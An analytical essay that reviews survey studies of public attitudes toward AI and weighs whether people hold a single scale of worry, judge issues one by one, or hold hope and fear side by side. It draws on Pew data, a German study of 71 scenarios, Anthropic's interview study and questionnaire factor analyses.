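The questionnaire in *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) has six statements in favour of AI and six against, so anyone who agrees with all of them scores in the middle. A single factor described the answers of 490 Americans poorly, but adding a second factor for the negative wording improved the fit. The general factor then accounted for 79% of the variation that the two explained, and the wording factor for 21%. A separate group of 150 German students took the questionnaire twice, about a month apart, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.80. People therefore seem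 to have a fairly stable general attitude to AI, which a habit of agreeing with statements can't explain.

However, the wording factor applied only to the six negative statements. Based on the strengths that Stein and colleagues report for the two factors, the share due to wording among those six is about 42%. Since Clearer Thinking asked only about harms, 42% is probably a better guide than 21%, though rating one's concern is not quite the same as agreeing with a statement. Applying it would shrink the general factor from about 50% of the variation to about 30%. That would still be a substantial common level of concern, but it would leave most of the variation unexplained.

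The way participants were recruited is a bigger problem than the small sample. With 403 people, the margin of error on a single correlation of 0.48 runs from about 0.40 to 0.55. But the participants had chosen to join Positly, the online platform Clearer Thinking used to find them. About three quarters said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI, so they may have had more organised views than the public does. Online participants who give every worry the same rating would also make the worries look more closely connected than they are.

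Other American surveys suggest that the result isn't limited to this group. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combined eight concerns about AI into one scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people, and it rises with the number of questions and the correlations between them. With eight questions, 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46, close to the 0.48 that Clearer Thinking found with a different list.

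Pew, whose data Rafe and colleagues used, recruits its panel by contacting randomly chosen addresses. Its survey asked about six concerns: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses. People who were more concerned about one tended to be more concerned about the others, with associations between 0.33 and 0.45 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. These associations could partly reflect how people habitually use rating scales, since all six questions used the same five-point scale.

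A survey that asks only about worries can't show whether hope belongs on the same scale. If we removed the two hope columns from the table of eight invented people, one factor would describe everyone well, and Grace, who expects great things from AI, would look just like Ruth. Travis M. accepts that people can be both very concerned about AI's dangers and optimistic about its benefits. When researchers include statements about both hope and worry, two factors sometimes fit better than one. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026) found this with Chinese students in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, and the *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* reports the same result. The wording factor that Stein and colleagues found might also partly be a real dimension of fear. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a single scale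 of worry than for a single scale from worry to hope.

### Worry for oneself and worry for society

Before they saw the 16 concerns, the Clearer Thinking participants rated how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. For their own lives, 36% chose one of the two lowest options and 35% chose one of the two highest. For society, the figures were 21% and 55%. Travis M. compared each person's two answers and found that 43% were more worried about society, 54% were equally worried about both, and 2.4% were more worried about themselves. The average gap between the two answers was about a tenth of the scale.

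A single level of worry could also produce this result, so it doesn't prove that people have two separate worries. Suppose each person has one level of worry, and it takes less worry to give a high rating for society than for one's own life. Most people would then rate society higher or, because the response scale has only a few steps, choose the same number for both. Hardly anyone would rate their own life higher. Society also includes the person answering, so it would be a little odd to worry more about oneself than about everyone.

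A weak correlation between ratings of personal and societal risk would be better evidence against a single scale. In the German study by Brauner and colleagues, however, the two correlated so strongly on every topic, among both experts and the public, that the researchers dropped the societal question from their analysis. People rated both risks for the same scenario, which probably encouraged similar answers. Still, the result suggests that one scale can measure both kinds of worry for most purposes.

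The view that people differ only in how worried they are will work less well where their personal circumstances differ. A retired teacher may expect AI to put millions of people out of work but know that she has no job to lose. Someone still working may expect the same for the country and fear being among the first to lose their job. The two could give identical answers about society and very different answers about themselves.

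## The view that people judge AI issue by issue

People may have no general belief about AI to measure. The word "AI" covers a program that reads X-rays, a drone that picks its own targets and a chatbot that does homework. Asking whether AI is good or bad may be like asking the same about chemicals. Most people could answer, but we couldn't infer from their answer what they think of painkillers or pesticides. On this view, people have separate beliefs about AI in medicine, hiring and war, and their opinion of "AI" depends on which of these comes to mind.

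### Medicine, jobs and elections

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 surveys in which American adults and AI experts predicted AI's effect on several areas of life over the next 20 years. The table gives the share who expected a very or somewhat positive effect.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
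| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| School education | 24% | 61% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| Arts and entertainment | 20% | 48% |
| News | 10% | 18% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |
| The United States overall | 17% | 56% |

Among adults in the general public, 44% expected AI to have a good effect on medical care and 9% expected it to have a good effect on elections, so at least 35% must have been optimistic about medical care but not about elections. By the same reasoning, at least 27% expected AI to improve medical care but did not expect it to be good for the country overall.

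The experts' answers are also hard to explain with a single general attitude. They were more than three times as likely as the public to be positive about AI's overall effect, but they weren't much more hopeful about elections, and 61% of them expected AI to harm elections, compared with 50% of the public. Part of that gap may exist because 23% of the public said they were unsure.

Even within the issue of jobs, the public's forecasts vary by occupation. Overall, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States. When Pew asked about particular occupations, 73% expected fewer cashiers, 59% fewer journalists, 43% fewer teachers, 33% fewer truck drivers and 23% fewer lawyers. The experts agreed with the public about cashiers and journalists, but were almost twice as likely to expect fewer truck drivers (62%). A person's forecast for jobs in general may therefore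 depend on which job they picture.

### Differences between issues and differences between people

These results show that people give different answers about different issues, but people could do that and still have a general level of worry. The table gives two sets of answers that three invented people, Priya, Sam and Lena, might give when asked to rate their worry about AI in three areas from 0 to 10.

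| | Set A: medicine | Set A: jobs | Set A: elections | Set B: medicine | Set B: jobs | Set B: elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 4 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sam | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Lena | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| **Average** | **2** | **5** | **7** | **2** | **5** | **7** |

Average worry is the same in both sets, low for medicine, higher for jobs and highest for elections, so the averages alone can't distinguish them. In set A, Priya is the most worried about every issue and Lena the least. The answers on any two issues correlate at 1, and you can get every number by adding a fixed amount for each issue to the person's general level of worry. In set B, all three people have the same total (14), so nobody is more worried overall than anyone else. Priya is the most worried of the three about medicine, Sam about jobs and Lena about elections.

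The claim that people judge AI issue by issue could mean that average ratings differ between issues, or that different people give the high ratings on different issues. The evidence for the first is much stronger. The second can't be tested with averages alone, because they don't show whether the same people give high ratings each time.

Pew's percentages fit both patterns. If people differ only in their general optimism, as in set A, nearly all of the 9% who were hopeful about elections should also have been hopeful about medical care. If their views on the two areas are unrelated, only 44% of that group, or about 4% of all adults, should have been hopeful about both. Telling these possibilities apart would require each person's answers to both questions.

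In the Clearer Thinking survey, the average correlation between concerns was 0.48, so its answers lie between set A and a population in which views on different issues are unrelated.

### Seventy-one scenarios

The German study by Brauner and colleagues covers far more issues than Pew's. It used 71 scenarios, and each person rated 15 of them. Each scenario was a statement about what AI will do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" or "AI considers humans as a threat". The team drew the scenarios from workshops and earlier research, and made sure they covered the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education.

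Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true (the researchers call this last rating "value"). They answered on six-point scales with no neutral option, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to 100.

A research company recruited a sample of 1,354 people chosen to resemble the German population, and the researchers kept 1,100 after removing those who rushed, failed an attention check or didn't finish. They found the 119 experts by emailing about 450 AI researchers and asking them to pass the invitation on. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and 11 of them said they had only basic knowledge of AI, so they don't represent the field as a whole.

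The table gives the average ratings that Brauner and colleagues report for nine of the scenarios, rounded to whole numbers.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood (public) | Risk (public) | Benefit (public) | Value (public) | Value (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 | 56 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 | 61 |
| drives cars independently | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 | 50 |
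| decides on medical treatments | 30 | 46 | 6 | −15 | 39 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −14 | −34 | 3 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 | −81 |
| makes political decisions | −17 | 63 | −31 | −50 | −29 |
| determines warfare | 24 | 66 | −23 | −51 | −45 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 | −92 |

The public gave a positive value to only 16 of the 71 scenarios, while the experts gave one to 33. But a different list of scenarios could have produced a higher or lower average, so the differences between scenarios are more informative than the average itself.

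Across the 71 scenarios, how likely people thought a development was barely correlated with how positively they rated it (0.05). They thought self-driving cars and criminal misuse were about equally likely, but they were mildly positive about the cars and strongly negative about the crime. This counts against the view that people have one broadly good or bad forecast, since the same public expected some developments it liked and many it didn't.

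### How risk and benefit add up to a verdict

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, used regression to see how closely the public's verdict on each scenario followed from its ratings of risk and benefit. Regression finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others. For the public, the result was:

value = 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

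For AI that carries out medical diagnoses, the average risk was 20.9 and the average benefit 32.3, so the formula predicts a value of about 14. The actual average was 16. For AI that makes political decisions, it predicts about −53, and the actual average was −50. Across all 71 scenarios, risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the variation in average value.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the same people gave all three ratings within moments of each other, and someone who considers a scenario safe and useful will almost by definition consider it positive. Averaging over about 230 people per scenario also removes most individual quirks. The formula doesn't show that people weigh risks and benefits before judging a scenario, since they may choose their risk and benefit ratings to match a feeling they already have.

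The researchers also compared people by averaging each person's 15 ratings of risk, benefit and value. People who saw more benefit or less risk than others also gave AI a higher value, but the weights and the share of variation explained were different.

| | Weight on risk | Weight on benefit | Variation in value explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, comparing scenarios | −0.50 | 0.71 | 96% |
| Public, comparing people | −0.36 | 0.70 | 82% |
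| Experts, comparing scenarios | −0.48 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Experts, comparing people | −0.20 | 0.62 | 55% |

News coverage has relied on comparisons between people rather than between scenarios. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that benefits influenced experts' judgments about three times as strongly as risks did, and that the public was far more sensitive to danger. Among the public, benefits had about twice the weight of risks. But when we compare scenarios, the two groups gave risk almost the same weight (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public), so both rated riskier uses of AI lower by a similar amount. The groups differ in the comparison between people, where experts who saw more risk than other experts did were not much more negative about AI.

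The comparison between people also gives some evidence of general attitudes. Older people saw more risk and less benefit in the scenarios they rated, while people who felt more prepared to deal with AI saw less risk and more benefit. These links were weak. Age and gender together explained about 4% of the differences between people in average risk ratings.

The design can't show how closely a person's views on particular issues are connected. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 46 members of the public would have rated any given pair, such as medical diagnoses and warfare, which is too few for a reliable correlation.

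### The public's narrower range

The public distinguished less sharply between scenarios than the experts did. The public's average value ratings ranged from −66 to 24, while the experts' ranged from −92 to 67. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, was about 21 points for the public's 71 averages and about 40 for the experts'. Brauner and colleagues take this to mean that experts have more nuanced views. Petrova describes the public as rating nearly everything close to "a baseline of generalized concern".

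Chance doesn't explain the difference. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so their averages will spread out more by chance, but removing the expected effect would lower the experts' figure only to about 38.

Some of the public's ratings are strange, however. On average, people rated AI that destroys humanity as more useful (−29) than AI that creates valuable works of art (−38), and gave it a slightly better value rating (−43) than AI that decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals (−46). Hardly anyone can have meant this. Some participants probably answered without much thought, which would pull every average towards zero, and others may have given mild ratings to an event they didn't think would happen.

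Careless answers could therefore make the public look less discerning than it is, but they are unlikely to fully explain the narrow range of answers. If careful respondents had answered like the experts, about 45% of all answers would have to be random to produce a range that narrow. That seems too many, given that the researchers had already removed people who rushed or failed the attention check.

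The public's ratings also followed much the same order as the experts', and the two groups' average value ratings correlated at 0.86. So people were responding to what the scenarios described, even if a general feeling about AI or a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale kept their ratings closer together.

The averages also don't show how much people disagree about each scenario. The public's individual value ratings had a standard deviation of about 58 points, and differences between the scenario averages account for only about an eighth of that variation (21² divided by 58²). For the experts, the share is more than twice as large. The rest of the public's variation combines people's general attitudes, their disagreements about particular issues, and noise. If two people thought hard about self-driving cars and reached opposite conclusions, the average of their ratings would not reflect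 either judgment.

### Who makes the decision

The labels that pollsters use, such as "medicine" or "work", may matter less to people than how much power AI has over them. In the 71-scenario study, ratings in both areas fell as that power grew. The public was positive about AI that improves health (24) or diagnoses illness (16), but negative about AI that decides on treatments (−15) and very negative about AI that "decides about our death" (−51). People were also positive about AI that helps with their own tasks (18), but negative about AI that decides who gets hired or dismissed (−46).

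An exploratory analysis in the published version of the study, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), supports the same conclusion. According to Petrova, the researchers grouped scenarios that had received similar ratings and found two main clusters. One contained supportive systems, such as health monitors and city-planning tools, which both experts and the public generally liked. The other contained systems that act autonomously and dominate people, for example by making political decisions or determining warfare. The public was quicker than the experts to treat this second cluster as a severe threat.

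If this is right, people don't form a separate opinion on each of the 71 issues. They may mostly ask whether AI is helping someone or taking charge, and so see a diagnostic program as a tool and an AI judge as AI taking over. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in the same survey chose human control and oversight as the most important aim for governing AI, more than chose any other aim.

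The clusters warrant caution because a program that groups scenarios by their ratings will tend to put the popular ones together and the unpopular ones together, whatever else they have in common. The researchers chose the labels "supportive" and "autonomous" afterwards, and some scenarios don't fit them well. A self-driving car is autonomous, but the public rated it slightly positively. Criminal misuse received the lowest rating of all, even though a human is in charge. A better test would randomly split the participants and describe the same system to one half as advising a doctor and to the other half as overruling her.

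The survey is also old by the standards of AI. According to Petrova, the researchers collected the German data in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. People who have since used AI at work or in a doctor's surgery may now judge those uses differently.

### Thinking, deciding and relationships

More recent forecasts still differ by area of life. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a regular survey of what AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) expect from AI. Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both the panel's overall verdicts on AI's effect on the United States over 20 years and its forecasts for particular abilities.

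| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 42.0% | 57.5% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% |
| People will get better at making difficult decisions | 36.9% | 58.3% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% |

People seem to judge AI's effects on problem-solving and relationships separately. At least 15% of the panel's public members must have expected AI to make people both better at solving problems and worse at forming relationships. Among the experts, at least 41% must have expected both. The public was almost evenly divided on difficult decisions, with 39% expecting people to get worse at making them.

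A favourable view of AI overall also didn't guarantee optimism about relationships. Experts were more positive than the public about everything else in the table, but just as pessimistic about relationships. At least a quarter of experts must have expected AI to be good for the country and bad for relationships. These views can be consistent, since someone may think that cures for diseases will matter more than lost friendships. Superforecasters were less pessimistic about relationships, with 50.9% expecting them to get worse, and 69.8% were positive about AI overall.

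The public's overall figure of 42% is far above the 17% in Pew's survey. Americans had probably not become that much more optimistic, given how negative other polls in 2026 were. People who agree to answer detailed forecasting questions may be unusually interested in AI, and Pew's respondents could say they were unsure or that the effects would be equally good and bad. The panel's percentages are therefore a poor guide to national opinion. The contrast between problem-solving and relationships is more useful, because the same kinds of people answered both questions.

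### How the setting changes the risks people think of

Surveys with a fixed list of issues can't show which risks people would think of for themselves. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, April 2026) reports a survey that let 960 Americans name the risks themselves. The researchers wrote 24 stories about using a fictional chatbot called Waso, mostly adapted from real incidents. The stories covered 12 types of failure, including made-up facts, biased data and malicious use.

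Each participant read one story. Half learned only how someone was using Waso and had to suggest what might go wrong. The other half also learned what went wrong. Everyone then described a possible consequence and said how likely it was.

Two of the stories involve the same type of failure, a lapse of common sense. In one, someone preparing a trivia night asks for African countries beginning with K, and Waso leaves out Kenya. In the other, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for a safe recipe, and Waso suggests one with a cereal that contains nuts. Participants who read about the trivia night mentioned false beliefs, wasted time and loss of trust, while those who read about the dinner mentioned bodily injury. The risks they named depended largely on the setting, whether or not they had read how Waso failed.

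General questions give a narrow picture of what people fear. When Li and colleagues asked about generative AI's impact before introducing a story, 12.8% of answers mentioned job losses, 11.6% the environment, and 10.4% the loss of creativity or critical thinking, while 42.9% were entirely positive. In response to the stories, participants described physical, financial and legal dangers that few had mentioned before. Most thought the dangers they described were likely, although they tended to rate physical harm as less likely than other kinds.

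People were much better at noticing failures that they could see on a screen. When participants had to suggest what might go wrong, 27.8% of their answers mentioned poor-quality output and 26.7% mentioned made-up information. Few mentioned malicious use or the way companies collect data, even when the researchers had designed the story around such a failure. The study's design partly explains the result for malicious use, because most stories cast the participant as the user and people don't readily imagine themselves using AI maliciously.

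The sample is also unusual because 93% of participants had used generative AI, and more than half of those users called themselves proficient. People who use AI less might know less about its everyday mistakes and more about its bad press. The few non-users in the study mentioned problematic data collection more often than users did.

The study is good evidence that people think of different risks in different settings. But each participant read only one story, so the study can't show whether the same people would be the most worried in every setting. Someone who feared for the dinner guest's life might or might not have seen harm in a bad trivia question.

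## The view that hope and fear sit side by side

People can have mixed feelings about a single use of AI, as well as different opinions of different uses. An Israeli lawyer interviewed for Anthropic's March 2026 study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, used AI to save time reviewing contracts but also wondered, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" If many people feel this way, hope and fear may be two separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, and we could infer little about how much someone fears from how much they hope for.

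Many people could have strong hopes and strong fears even if the two were not separate dimensions. Suppose everyone in a town rates both their hope and their fear between 7 and 9 out of 10, and each person's two ratings add up to 16. More hopeful people are then always less fearful, so a single scale is enough to rank the whole town. To show that hope and fear are separate dimensions, researchers also have to find that they vary at least partly independently.

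### Enthusiasm and worry in Britain

Mixed feelings seem to be common. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and asked about enthusiasm and worry separately. Of these adults, 77.3% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 69.6% felt worried about the potential risks. These shares add up to 146.9%, so at least 46.9% must have felt both.

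Much of that agreement was mild, though. Only 35.3% strongly agreed that they were enthusiastic and 30.8% that they were worried, so possibly nobody strongly agreed with both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 11% would have strongly agreed with both. The statements also referred to "possible" benefits and "potential" risks, and it is easy to agree that a technology might do both some good and some harm.

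Enthusiasm and worry were probably related. People who used chatbots at least once a week were much more likely than others to be enthusiastic and much less likely to be worried, even after Enock and Margetts controlled for age, gender, education and politics. Men and more right-wing people also tended to be more enthusiastic and less worried. We would expect this pattern if people's views fell on a single scale from worry to hope. The age results fit a single scale less well, because older people were less worried but no more enthusiastic.

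The participants came from Prolific, and about 68% used chatbots every week, compared with 35% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. If weekly users had made up 35% of the sample and the gap between them and other participants had stayed the same, roughly 66% of participants would have been enthusiastic and 76% worried. At least 42% would still have agreed with both statements.

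### Hopes and their matching fears

The Israeli lawyer was one of 80,508 people in the interview study, which covered 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to take part during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, using a fixed list of questions and follow-ups adapted to the answers. The questions covered what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their vision or values. Anthropic then used Claude to sort the transcripts by what people wanted, what they feared and how they felt about AI overall.

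The researchers paired five benefits with harms that the same abilities might cause. The table gives the share of people who discussed each one and the share who had seen the harm for themselves.

| Benefit | Discussed the benefit | Matching harm | Discussed the harm | Had seen the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | Losing the ability to think for oneself | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% |
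| Emotional support | 16% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | Extra work that cancels out the saving | 18% | 17% |
| Economic gain | 28% | Losing work or income | 18% | 4% |

Each benefit and its matching harm came up in the same interview 1.6 to 3 times as often as they would by chance. The link was strongest between emotional support and dependence. The shares of people who discussed each topic add up to 28%, but only 22% discussed at least one, so about 6% must have discussed both. If the two topics were unrelated, only about 2% would have.

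People who valued a benefit of AI were more likely than others to mention the corresponding harm, the opposite of what we would expect if people simply liked or disliked AI. Those who were excited about emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about not getting it. Anthropic concludes that people organise their views around what they value, such as learning or human connection, rather than dividing into optimists and pessimists. This is plausible, because someone who confides in a chatbot every night has more reason to think about both comfort and dependence than someone who never does.

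About 60% of the people who valued emotional support from AI did not discuss becoming dependent on it. Overlap was more common for decisions, where more than half of the people who praised AI's help also complained about unreliable answers. But most of those complaints came from experience. A person who says that a chatbot is useful but often wrong is describing a product they have used, which is not quite the same as having strong hopes and strong fears about the future.

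The link was weakest for economic hopes and fears. They correlated at 0.16, compared with an average of 0.25 for the five pairs. About 8% of people discussed both, when chance would predict 5%. This may be because economic gains and losses can easily go to different people. Fear of losing work was spread fairly evenly across types of job, but 47% of independent workers, such as entrepreneurs and small business owners, described real economic gains from AI, compared with 14% of people who worked for institutions. Freelance creative workers were unusual in that nearly as many had experienced insecurity (17%) as gains (23%). Concern about jobs and the economy was also the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall, so hope and fear were least linked on the issue that seems to matter most to people's general opinion of AI.

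The study has serious limits as evidence about the public. All the participants used Claude, and 67% felt positive about AI overall. People who see little in AI that would make up for losing their jobs would be unlikely to have an account, and if they don't, interviews with users can't show whether they form a separate group. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the subject and used its own product to interview participants and classify their answers. Some participants may have been more polite about AI because they were talking to one.

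A more specific problem is that the interviewer asked for a hope and then asked what would go against it, which could easily lead people to name the matching fear. Anthropic acknowledges this, but argues that if the interview had caused the pattern, the ratios would be about the same for all five pairs. That argument is weak, because the highest possible ratio depends on how common a topic is. Half of the participants discussed saving time, so that benefit and its matching harm could never come up together more than twice as often as chance would predict. For emotional support and dependence, the limit is about six times the chance rate.

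Talkative people could also create a positive link between any two topics, because they mention more topics overall. A better test would compare the matching pairs of hopes and fears with mismatched ones, such as hope for emotional support and fear of losing work. If the mismatched pairs were just as strongly linked, talkativeness would be a better explanation than mixed feelings.

### One score or two

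Psychologists who design questionnaires about AI disagree about whether to give each person one score or two. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, a review of these questionnaires, describes several that treat an attitude to AI as a single tendency to judge it favourably or unfavourably. Schepman and Rodway argued for two scores in *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2020).

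In May 2019, Schepman and Rodway gave 99 British workers 32 statements about AI. Half were favourable, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and half were unfavourable. They dropped 12 statements that fitted badly with the rest and ran a factor analysis on the other 20. The 12 remaining favourable statements loaded on one factor and the eight remaining unfavourable ones on another.

At least 62 of the 99 workers agreed both that AI has many beneficial applications and that it threatens people's job security, since 86 agreed with the first statement and 75 with the second. But people who scored higher on the positive factor tended to score lower on the negative one, with a correlation of −0.59. (The published figure is +0.59 because Schepman and Rodway reversed the scores for unfavourable statements.) If both scores follow a bell curve, about 15% of people would still be above average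 in both hope and fear, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated.

Schepman and Rodway also checked whether a general attitude behind all 20 statements was strong enough to justify a single score. This attitude accounted for 48% of the variation the factors explained, far below their 85% cut-off, so they advised against combining the two scores.

A sample of 99 is small for this kind of analysis, but later work has produced the same two factors. *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022) confirmed them, and the Hungarian adaptation, *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, lists Germany, China, Italy, Korea and Turkey among the countries where other teams have done the same. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) reports that a ten-statement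 version still needed two scores for a representative sample of 500 people in the UK in 2024. Schepman and Rodway consider it important for such a questionnaire to capture ambivalence.

Stein and colleagues, who designed the 12-statement questionnaire ATTARI-12, disagree. They argue that acceptance and fear are opposite ends of the same spectrum, and they set out to build a questionnaire with one score. Their general factor had a 79% share, against 21% for negative wording, and they judged this strong enough to justify a single score. ATTARI-12 would also fail the 85% cut-off, although the comparison is rough because the two teams used different models.

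Schepman and Rodway, like Stein and colleagues, found a general attitude to AI plus something extra that the unfavourable statements have in common. The two teams disagree mainly about how large the extra part is and what to call it. Schepman and Rodway see it as part of a separate negative attitude, while Stein and colleagues see it as a side effect of wording. When Li and colleagues gave Chinese students a translation of ATTARI-12, Stein and colleagues' own scale, they found two factors.

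The choice of statements probably explains much of the gap between 48% and 79%. ATTARI-12 covers people's thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour towards AI in general, with favourable and unfavourable statements about each. Someone who wants to use AI can hardly want to avoid it too. Schepman and Rodway's statements cover more varied topics, and a person can consistently believe that AI can provide new economic opportunities and that people use it for spying. We therefore expect one main dimension when researchers ask for an overall verdict, and two when they ask about separate benefits and harms.

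Some evidence suggests that the negative factor reflects more than the wording of the questions. In the 2019 survey, Schepman and Rodway also measured attitudes to technology in general. Optimism about technology predicted both the positive and negative AI scores, while insecurity about it, such as thinking it unsafe to do financial business online, predicted only the negative score. But the insecurity questions are also negative statements, so a habit of answering such statements in a particular way could produce the same link.

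A cleaner test would word some fears favourably ("My job is safe from AI") and some hopes unfavourably ("AI will do little for medicine"). The second factor would be a side effect of wording if answers about job safety grouped with the other favourably worded statements, and a measure of fear if they grouped with the other statements about harm.

### Three attempts to sort people into groups

If hope and fear vary partly independently, some people should have a lot of both and others little of either. Three teams have looked for such groups using latent class analysis. Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, used a nationally representative American survey. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of Swedes, about a quarter of whom took part. Rafe and colleagues used the Pew survey in which Americans answered questions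 about AI and local driving. Their article also gives the date of Bao's survey and the sizes of its groups.

| | Bao and colleagues | Fors Connolly and colleagues | Rafe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | US, 2020 | Sweden, June to October 2024 | US, August 2024 |
| People | 2,700 | 1,026 | 5,255 |
| Questions behind the groups | Perceived risks and benefits of AI | Whether AI will lead to two good outcomes and three bad ones (yes or no) | Six concerns, excitement versus concern, trust in AI, and views on regulation |
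| Groups | Negative (more risk than benefit), 33.3%; ambivalent (both high), 28.5%; tepid (slightly more benefit than risk), 24.0%; ambiguous (both moderate), 7.5%; indifferent (both low), 6.6% | Optimists, 46.7%; ambivalents, 42.2%; sceptics, 11.2% | Concerned Pragmatists, 42.8%; Extreme Alarm, 29.1%; Moderate Skeptics, 17.5%; AI Ambivalent, 10.6% |

All three teams call one of their groups ambivalent, but they use the word for different kinds of people. Bao's ambivalent group saw high risks and high benefits, as Grace does in the table of eight invented people. In Sweden, 81% of the ambivalents expected major medical breakthroughs, and most also expected mass unemployment (70%), serious damage to democracy (69%) and superintelligent machines beyond human control (65%). But 83% of all Swedish respondents expected medical breakthroughs, and only 30% of the ambivalents expected a major improvement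 in living standards, compared with 60% of the optimists. Many of the ambivalents might be better described as pessimists who expect medicine to improve.

The "AI Ambivalent" group in the Pew data was the least worried of the four. Depending on the harm, between 46% and 63% of its members were "not too" or "not at all" concerned, and 44% were more excited than concerned about AI. So the figures of 28.5%, 42.2% and 10.6% do not all measure how common ambivalence is.

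Much of this difference comes from the questions. Rafe and colleagues included six questions about harms and none about benefits alone. The closest one asked people to weigh excitement against concern. The answers would therefore barely distinguish Grace from Ruth, and no analysis of them could have found a distinct group with both strong hopes and strong fears.

The Swedish survey gives better evidence that hope and fear can vary separately. From the sizes of the three groups and their typical answers, we can estimate the correlations between answers across the whole sample. Expecting mass unemployment had a correlation of about 0.27 with expecting damage to democracy, but about −0.06 with expecting better living standards and 0.02 with expecting medical breakthroughs. By the same estimate, about 15% of the Swedes expected both mass unemployment and much better living standards. Yes-or-no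 answers tend to produce low correlations, so the contrast between 0.27 and the two figures near zero matters more than their exact size. The estimates also assume that the three-group model is right, although it fit the answers reasonably well.

A scale from pessimist to optimist also has no clear place for the Swedish sceptics. None of them expected better living standards, and only 8% expected mass unemployment. However, some may have answered "no" to finish the survey faster, because anyone who said an outcome would happen then had to say when. Fors Connolly and colleagues were mainly interested in timing, but they formed the groups only from the yes-or-no answers. Sceptics were also less likely than optimists to say they knew much about AI, so some may have answered "no" because they hadn't thought about the question.

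### Kinds of people or degrees of feeling

Latent class analysis can sort people into groups with low, medium and high worry even when worry varies continuously, just as people can be sorted into short, medium and tall. Finding groups therefore doesn't show that people come in distinct kinds.

Rafe and colleagues reject that reading of their four groups, but their results mostly support it. On all six harms, Moderate Skeptics typically answered "somewhat concerned", Concerned Pragmatists "very concerned" and the Extreme Alarm group "extremely concerned", while the AI Ambivalent group gave the lowest ratings. The groups therefore correspond closely to the points on the answer scale. Across the three more worried groups, in the same order, the share who distrust AI in important decisions rose from 46% to 68% to 79%, and the share who think regulation has not gone far enough rose from 44% to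 65% to 67%.

The number of groups also looks fairly arbitrary. Rafe and colleagues chose it partly by using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a penalised measure of fit for which lower is better. The BIC was still falling when they stopped at seven groups. They settled on four because the improvements were getting smaller and the five-group version included a group with only 1.5% of the sample. That is a sensible way to choose a convenient number, but it isn't evidence that the population contains four groups.

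Within a group, answers to different questions should also be unrelated, yet 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were still related. We would expect this if members of the same group differed in how worried they were, because the more worried members would give higher ratings to everything. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to the questions' shared answer formats, which may well have contributed.

Rafe and colleagues' best evidence that the groups differ in kind comes from a question about whether AI or humans drive better. If the groups differed only in how worried they were, the most worried group, Extreme Alarm, should have favoured human drivers most. Instead, the Moderate Skeptics did, averaging 2.64 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.42 for the Extreme Alarm group. The gap is probably too large to be chance. Rafe and colleagues attribute it to trust, but their own figures count against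 that, since the Extreme Alarm group distrusted AI far more than the Moderate Skeptics did. The result remains unexplained and is one exception to a pattern that otherwise looks like differences in degree.

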